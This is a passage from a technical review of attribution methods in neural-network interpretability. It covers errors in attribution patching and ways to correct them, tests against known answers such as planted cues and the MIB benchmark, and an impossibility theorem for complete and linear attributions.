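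The results on facts are harder to accept, because a separate path integral for each head should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet it leaves errors of 32% to 64%, about the same as the five-step correction. Zhang and Wang also tried 35 steps on names in Pythia-410M, and the error was 18.5%, slightly more than with ten. Smaller steps should have reduced the error if coarse steps were causing it, so much of the remaining error probably has another source, perhaps a mismatch between what the estimates and the reference measurements cover.

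The errors can change a head's ranking substantially. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates its effect as 0.174, which ranks it 27th, while the second-order estimate of 0.404 ranks it 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

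$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

This score is 1.32 for the misplaced head. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. The first-order estimate for $u$ in the example network is zero, which counts as infinitely unreliable under the paper's convention. The score would rightly flag $u$, but the correction would leave the estimate at zero.

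### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang's main conclusion is that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component, not in the component's own nonlinearity. For an MLP unit with input $z$ and activation function $f$, a correction based on the unit alone would be $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\,\delta^2$. They found that the second derivative of the output score was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$ and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with $f''(z)$ gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

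This shows that the local formula is useless, but it's weaker evidence about where the error arises. Let $m$ be the score as a function of the unit's output. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the score with respect to $z$ is

$$m'(f(z))\,f''(z) + m''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2$$

The local formula leaves out $m'$, the slope of the score with respect to the unit's output. That slope differs from unit to unit, so $f''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the total even if the unit's own nonlinearity caused nearly all of the error.

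Another of their results suggests that for MLP units the error often comes from the unit's own activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% when they patched a unit's input and 4.3% when they patched its output, and the only difference is that patching the output skips the activation function. The figures for Pythia-2.8B were similar, at 35.4% and 6.2%. The downstream explanation is better supported for attention heads, because they patched the heads' outputs, after the softmax, so all the remaining nonlinearity is downstream.

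When using attribution patching on MLP units, it is better to patch the output where possible, because the first-order estimate is then fairly accurate without correction.

### Spending a few exact measurements

A correction is worth using only if it takes less computation than measuring the effect directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both on Qwen3-8B. One product $H\delta$ took about 0.13 seconds, and one exact occlusion, run in batches of 16, took about 0.009 seconds. Correcting each component separately to second order therefore took about 15 times as long as occluding it.

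The second-order correction saves time only when one product serves many components, as in Zhang and Wang's method, but sharing the product adds interactions between components to each estimate. Suppose the score is $(a + b)^2$ with $a = b = 1$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the score from 4 to 1, a fall of 3. The first-order estimate is a fall of 4, and the second-order term for $a$ alone reduces it to the correct value of 3. If we compute one product for both changes and read off the part belonging to $a$, that part also contains the interaction between $a$ and $b$, which reduces the estimate to 2. Such interactions can be large. Across all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B, a typical head's combined interaction terms were about 77 times its own second derivative.

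Zhang and colleagues take a different route and learn the errors from a small sample. On one prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution-patching estimate for every unit in a layer.
2. Measure 64 units exactly, drawn evenly from small to large estimates, and record how far each estimate was off.
3. Add the median of those 64 errors to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
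4. Spend the rest of a budget of 256 exact measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

This works because the errors within one prompt tend to be in the same direction. We use the median because a few units have huge errors, which would distort the mean. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.5, the median is 0.02, which is close to four of the five, but the one large error raises the mean to 0.116.

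In Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 MLP units, the method lowered the average error by 17% on names, 26% on facts and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with using the same computing time to measure the largest estimates exactly and making no corrections. The next table also includes plain attribution patching, on a smaller set of prompts, and gives the total error as a percentage of the total true effect.

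| Method | Names | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| Exact measurement plus the learned shift | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

The gains are real but small in absolute terms because attribution patching was already accurate here. Both methods that use exact measurements found nearly all of the ten most important units. When Zhang and colleagues took the shift from the 256 largest estimates instead of a representative sample, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on names in Gemma.

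A component's error also tends to be similar across prompts, so a correction learned on some prompts can be reused on others. On prompts about facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reusing corrections cut the error in attention heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% relative to uncorrected estimates, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. But on prompts about names in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The exact measurements on each prompt were mainly of heads with large estimates, and a head's error on the prompts where it was measured may differ from its error on the others.

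### Two robot models

The estimate can work much better on some models than on others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting it, and measured how much each layer affected the distance between the predicted movements and a recorded demonstration. They then repeated the measurement with activation patching on some of the layers.

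| Model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without changes of direction | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching takes less compute than activation patching, and for GR00T N1.7 its estimates are nearly as good as the real measurements. For π0.5, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and leaving out the instructions with a changed direction helps only slightly. In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of a changed direction was close to zero or slightly positive, while the effect measured by activation patching was strongly negative.

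Wulff and Cangelosi suggest saturation or a threshold as the cause, which would resemble what happens at $u$. They didn't test this, and the two models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to identify the cause. The correlations for π0.5 also come from a modest number of measurements. Still, a researcher who used only attribution patching on π0.5 would have seen no sign of the problem. Activation patching on a few dozen components, including some with small estimates, takes little time and would have revealed it.

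## Tests in which the right answer is known

Studies of attribution patching count an estimate as correct when it matches activation patching, which Zhang and Wang call the "gold-standard" causal test. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the result of patching. But it can't show whether derivatives or occlusion better measure what a network relies on, because it treats occlusion as correct by definition. Occlusion can mismeasure reliance because the replacement value may insert false information, the altered activations may be unlike any real ones, or a redundant unit may compensate for what was removed.

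Tests of heatmaps have a similar problem. Region perturbation, ROAR and their relatives all assume that removing an important feature changes the output more than removing an unimportant one, as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* points out. It also notes that methods based on Shapley values score relatively low on these tests. That could mean the methods are poor, or only that they treat redundant features differently from the test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that such a test counts whichever of two redundant features it removes first as useless. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who removed units from scene classifiers.)

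A researcher can detect such errors only if they already know what the network relies on. They can train the network on data in which only a planted cue predicts the label, or build it to implement a known algorithm.

### Planting a cue in the data

Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared heatmaps across pairs of models trained so that a feature should matter more to one than to the other, and found that some methods tend to overstate unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a model in such a test may learn to use something other than the planted feature, even when that feature predicts the label. They tested a model trained on similar images of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label. The model was accurate when given only the animal, only the background, or both, so a correct heatmap need not highlight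 only the background.

Their own test makes every feature except the cue useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$, the labels are random.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark or a blurred region, to the images that now have one of the two labels.
3. Train a network, and check that its accuracy is higher than it could be without the cue.
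4. Measure how much of the heatmap falls on the region of the cue.

Without the cue, no model can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for random labels. A network that gets 95% of new images right must therefore be using the cue. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the cue's region, the share of the heatmap in that region is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

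and should be close to 1. The region has to include every place where a cue might appear, since the network can also use the cue's absence as evidence for the other label.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP. GradCAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, and SHAP estimates Shapley values for the inputs. None consistently gave a share near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a random heatmap would get 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The networks came to depend more on the cue as their accuracy rose during training, but the share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

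Zhou and colleagues also ran versions in which the original features kept some of their value. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 1 with the cue, 0.5 with nothing and at most $r$ with only the original features. The cue's Shapley value is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = 0.75 - \tfrac{r}{2}$$

out of a total of 0.5, which is a share of at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$ the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose, as it should, and plain gradients followed the predicted range only on images that contained the watermark. Neither method showed this pattern for the other cues. This version is a less independent test, though, because it uses the Shapley value to decide the right answer.

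The random-label results are good evidence against relying on these heatmaps to locate an unknown cue, but weaker evidence that the derivatives are wrong. High accuracy shows that the cue determines the label, but the output score may still vary a little with the rest of the image, and a sensitivity map should show that variation. Even a faint background can also greatly reduce the cue's share, because it covers so many pixels. If the cue covers 1% of the pixels and its derivatives are ten times as large as those elsewhere, its share is only about 9%, even though the cue would be easy to see on the map.

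Other tests control the images. *FunnyBirds*, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pictures of birds whose parts a researcher can remove cleanly, without the confusion that a grey square causes. But if the effect of removing a part defines the right answer, a method that removes the same parts is correct by construction. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting that fixes the right answer in advance. It also runs removal-based tests there, so it can check the tests as well as the heatmaps. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real data and trained networks, and presents them as a laboratory for trying out a method before using it elsewhere.

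### Cues that a network ignores

A method that highlights every watermark would do well on a network that uses watermarks and badly on one that doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both kinds of network. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. As the cue, they added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of only one class.

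To test whether a network relied on a cue to predict a class, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the class, inserted the cue, and counted how many switched to the class. They considered the network to rely on the cue if over 85% switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. This procedure intervenes on the input, so it would favour occlusion, but they didn't include occlusion among the methods they tested.

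They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a visual similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The table shows the results for the hospital tag. In each cell, the first number is for networks that rely on the tag and the second is for normal networks shown the same tag.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
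|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation has the best first numbers, but it also highlights the tag strongly in networks that ignore it. On dog breeds, plain gradients match the ideal map slightly better when the network does not rely on the tag. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. The heatmap may still show sensitivity accurately, since changing the tag could change the score without changing the label. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on it.

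Adebayo and colleagues also considered the case where nobody suspects a cue and only ordinary images are available. They compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the methods would not reveal a tag or stripes. For three of the methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 with the tag, so the maps did differ. But two networks trained separately may give different maps anyway, and the person looking at them would not know which differences matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown cues. It compares explanations from networks with and without a hidden cue and argues that some methods may be effective.

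Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which uses derivatives along a concept direction in a hidden layer. When they tested directly for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, and it did not indicate reliance on either in normal networks. It failed to detect the blur. TCAV can't find an unknown cue, because someone has to supply examples of the concept first.

Comparing plain gradients with TCAV comes close to measuring the effect of depth on a known cue, since both use derivatives but take them at different layers. However, TCAV also uses labelled examples and a statistical test, which a heatmap lacks, so the hidden layer may not be why TCAV gives fewer false alarms.

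In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible cues. Among those people, the median rating for the network that relied on a cue was 2 with TCAV results, 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty network. But people with TCAV results also rated the normal network lower, at 3 compared with 4 for SmoothGrad. The gap between the two networks was one point for both methods, so TCAV may have made people more cautious in general. Without the warning, the median rating of the faulty network was 3 for every explanation method.

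### Networks with a known algorithm

A planted cue determines what a network must take from its input, but not which hidden units carry that information. To test measures of hidden features, researchers need a network whose internal workings they know. The Tracr compiler produces one by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. Every unit then has a known role, but the weights may look little like those that training produces. InterpBench, a later collection, instead contains transformers trained to follow a prescribed algorithm.

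*MIB* follows InterpBench in one of its tests. The test uses a small transformer, with six layers of four attention heads, trained to complete the sentences about Mary and John using a simplified version of the known circuit. Each method scores the connections between components. Because the connections in the circuit are known, the method can be graded by the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. For example, if two connections in the circuit score 0.9 and 0.4 and three others score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the connection in the circuit scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives 0.83.

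For ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, *MIB* uses a different test. It keeps the connections with the highest scores and patches all the others with activations from a contrasting prompt. Let $m$ be the difference between the output scores of the two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in the full network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

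where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything patched. If $m$ is 4 in the full network, −2 with everything patched and 1 for the circuit, then $f = 3/6 = 0.5$. *MIB* repeats this for circuits of different sizes and averages the distance between $f$ and 1, so a lower result is better.

The next table shows both kinds of result. Higher scores are better for the known circuit, and lower scores are better in the other columns. "Names" is the task about Mary and John, and "Choice" is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

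| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Path integral, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Path integral, varying each layer's activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

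Attribution patching here multiplies the change in one component's output by the derivative at the input of the component that receives it. The path integrals average that derivative over several steps between the contrasting prompt and the original. Varying the input embeddings requires one set of steps for the whole network, while varying the activations requires a separate set for each layer.

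Only the known-circuit test compares scores with a known mechanism. It shows that derivatives can find such a circuit much better than chance, but it doesn't establish which gradient method is best. The test used a single small network, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths may mean little.

The score of 0.28 for direct patching is strange. *MIB* suggests two reasons why direct patching doesn't always score best: it was so slow that the designers used fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately. Using fewer examples should add noise and push the score towards 0.5, but 0.28 means that the ranking is mostly reversed, and flipping it would give 0.72. One possible cause is the way the test treats negative effects. Direct patching should also do well on this network because InterpBench's training method uses patching. It trains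 the network so that swapping in an activation has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Until someone explains the reversal, the score is weak evidence that occlusion is bad at finding mechanisms.

### Judging occlusion by occlusion

Direct patching won't necessarily do best, even though all the other scores in the table are based on patching. The test patches many connections together, while direct patching scores them one at a time.

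The example network shows how this can favour a path integral. Suppose a circuit may keep only one of $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$, with the other two set to zero. Keeping $h_A$ gives a score of 2 out of 3, so $f = 2/3$, while keeping $h_C$ gives $f = 1/3$. Single occlusion gives the three units scores of 0, 0 and 1, so it selects $h_C$. Integrated gradients gives them 1.09, 0.91 and 1, so it selects $h_A$. Single occlusion produces the worse circuit, even though its scores are exact, because it gives redundant units a score of 0.

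The comparison between replacement values is more circular. On names in GPT-2, where lower scores are better, attribution patching scores 0.03 with activations from a contrasting prompt, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with fitted constants. *MIB* describes this as expected, since the evaluation also uses contrasting prompts. On the known circuit, where higher scores are better, the order reverses, with 0.73 for contrasting prompts, 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for fitted constants. The reversal is small, but the large advantage of contrasting prompts on GPT-2 doesn't carry over to the test with a known answer.

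*MIB* also reports the average of $f$ itself, for researchers who want the components that help with a task. Higher is better, and the value can exceed 1 because leaving out components that work against the correct answer makes a circuit's preference for it stronger than the full network's. The path integral that varies the input reached 3.20 on names in Gemma-2-2B. A circuit with such a high score helps show what promotes the answer but poorly describes how the full network behaves, so *MIB* keeps the two scores separate.

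A second part of *MIB* tests whether a method can find a concept, such as the continent of a city, in a layer's activations. The test patches the part of the activations that the method identified from one prompt into another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. In Gemma-2-2B, distributed alignment search scored 75% on continents, averaged over layers, compared with 66% for selected ordinary units and 64% for selected sparse-autoencoder latents. Distributed alignment search trains its directions to succeed at this kind of patching, which accounts for part of its lead.

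The right answer in that part of *MIB* is also a hypothesis. For two-digit addition, *MIB* assumes that models compute a variable for whether to carry a one. Every method did badly, and the results for Gemma-2-2B were no better than chance. *MIB* leaves open whether the methods failed or the models contain no such variable. If the network had been built to carry the one, the same result would have clearly shown that the methods failed.

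*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on *MIB*, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged three gradient estimates with the results of a slower method that learns which connections to prune. On the names task in GPT-2, this combination had an average $f$ of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for direct patching and 1.85 for the path integral that varies the input.

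A second team resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. On names, its circuits stayed within 0.04 of the full network on average in all four models tested. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the distance was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its distance on names was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, not far from the 0.72 for random scores.

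The competition shows progress at finding circuits that keep working when everything else is patched. Because none of the entries has a score on the known circuit, we can't tell whether the new methods are better at recovering a mechanism that someone built into the network.

No test in this section evaluates both input derivatives and hidden-layer occlusion on the same known cue. The planted-cue studies compare heatmaps and one internal method, TCAV, while *MIB* compares only internal methods. To compare the two measures directly, researchers would have to train a network to depend on a cue and know which of its units carry that cue. They could then check whether the derivatives highlight the cue's pixels and whether occluding those units removes the cue's effect.

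### An impossibility theorem

Tests with known answers can show that a method fails on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general failure for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

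If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, any complete and linear method must score feature $j$ as the value of its function at the input minus that function's average value over the baseline. The example network is such a sum, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ reach the output by separate routes. With a baseline of zero, these methods all give $x_1$ a score of 2.

Very different networks would produce the same score. The first row of the table is the example network, and the other two rows replace the contribution of $x_1$ with another function. In each case $x_1 = 3$.

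| Contribution of $x_1$ | Complete and linear score | Derivative | Effect of raising $x_1$ to 3.3 | Fall when $x_1$ is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 2, then stays flat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ | 2 | 0.67 | +0.2 | 2 |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{5}{3})$ | 2 | −1 | −0.3 | 2 |

Someone who wants to raise the output and sees only the score of 2 can't tell whether to raise $x_1$, lower it or leave it alone. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow.

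To state the theorem, suppose a user has to decide between two behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", and sees only the attribution. Let $p$ be the user's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and $q$ the lowest probability over all models with the second. For any complete and linear method,

$$p + q \le 1$$

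A coin toss already achieves $p = q = 0.5$, so in the worst case the attribution adds nothing.

The proof generalises the table by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. One can build this model by fixing the function near the input and changing it further away until the comparison with the baseline gives the required value. Two models with opposite behaviours can therefore have the same attribution. If the user answers "rises" with probability $h$ on seeing that value, they are right with probability $h$ for one model and $1 - h$ for the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

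The argument requires a class of models that includes such bent functions, as ReLU networks do. It also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the user asks what happens when $x_1$ drops to the baseline value of zero, the theorem doesn't apply, and the score of 2 in the table is exactly right.

Occlusion with zero gives redundant features no credit, so it isn't complete in general and the theorem doesn't cover it. It still can't distinguish the three networks in the table, because it measures only the effect of setting a feature to zero.

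Plain derivatives are not complete either, and the table shows that they do separate the three networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the derivative is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature. As printed, their proposition fixes one size of change for a whole class of models, which seems too strong, because a function may be flat at the input and start to climb just beyond any distance fixed in advance. In the example network, the derivative at $x_1 = 3$ is zero, and the output stays constant until $x_1$ falls below 1.25. If the cap began at 2.99 instead, the derivative at 3 would still be zero, but the output would change once $x_1$ fell by more than 0.01. The size of change for which the derivative is reliable therefore depends on the network and cannot be determined from the derivative alone.

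The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this rate for a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They show that under mild conditions, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also tested trained networks on eight standard data sets. For each feature, they made 20 copies of an input with that feature shifted by up to 10% of its range, ran the network on all of them, and treated the outputs as the right answer. They checked whether the attribution predicted the better direction to move the feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on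 simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing. The image test scored individual pixels, so its results may be weak evidence about larger regions.

They recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model with that change, as many times as necessary. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the user observes the behaviour instead of inferring it from a summary. The method requires one run per altered input, and the answer covers only the changes tried. Hidden-layer occlusion is a direct evaluation of this kind, and it tests one replacement at one place in the network. To find out what happens when $x_1$ rises to 3.3, one has to run the network with $x_1 = 3.3$.
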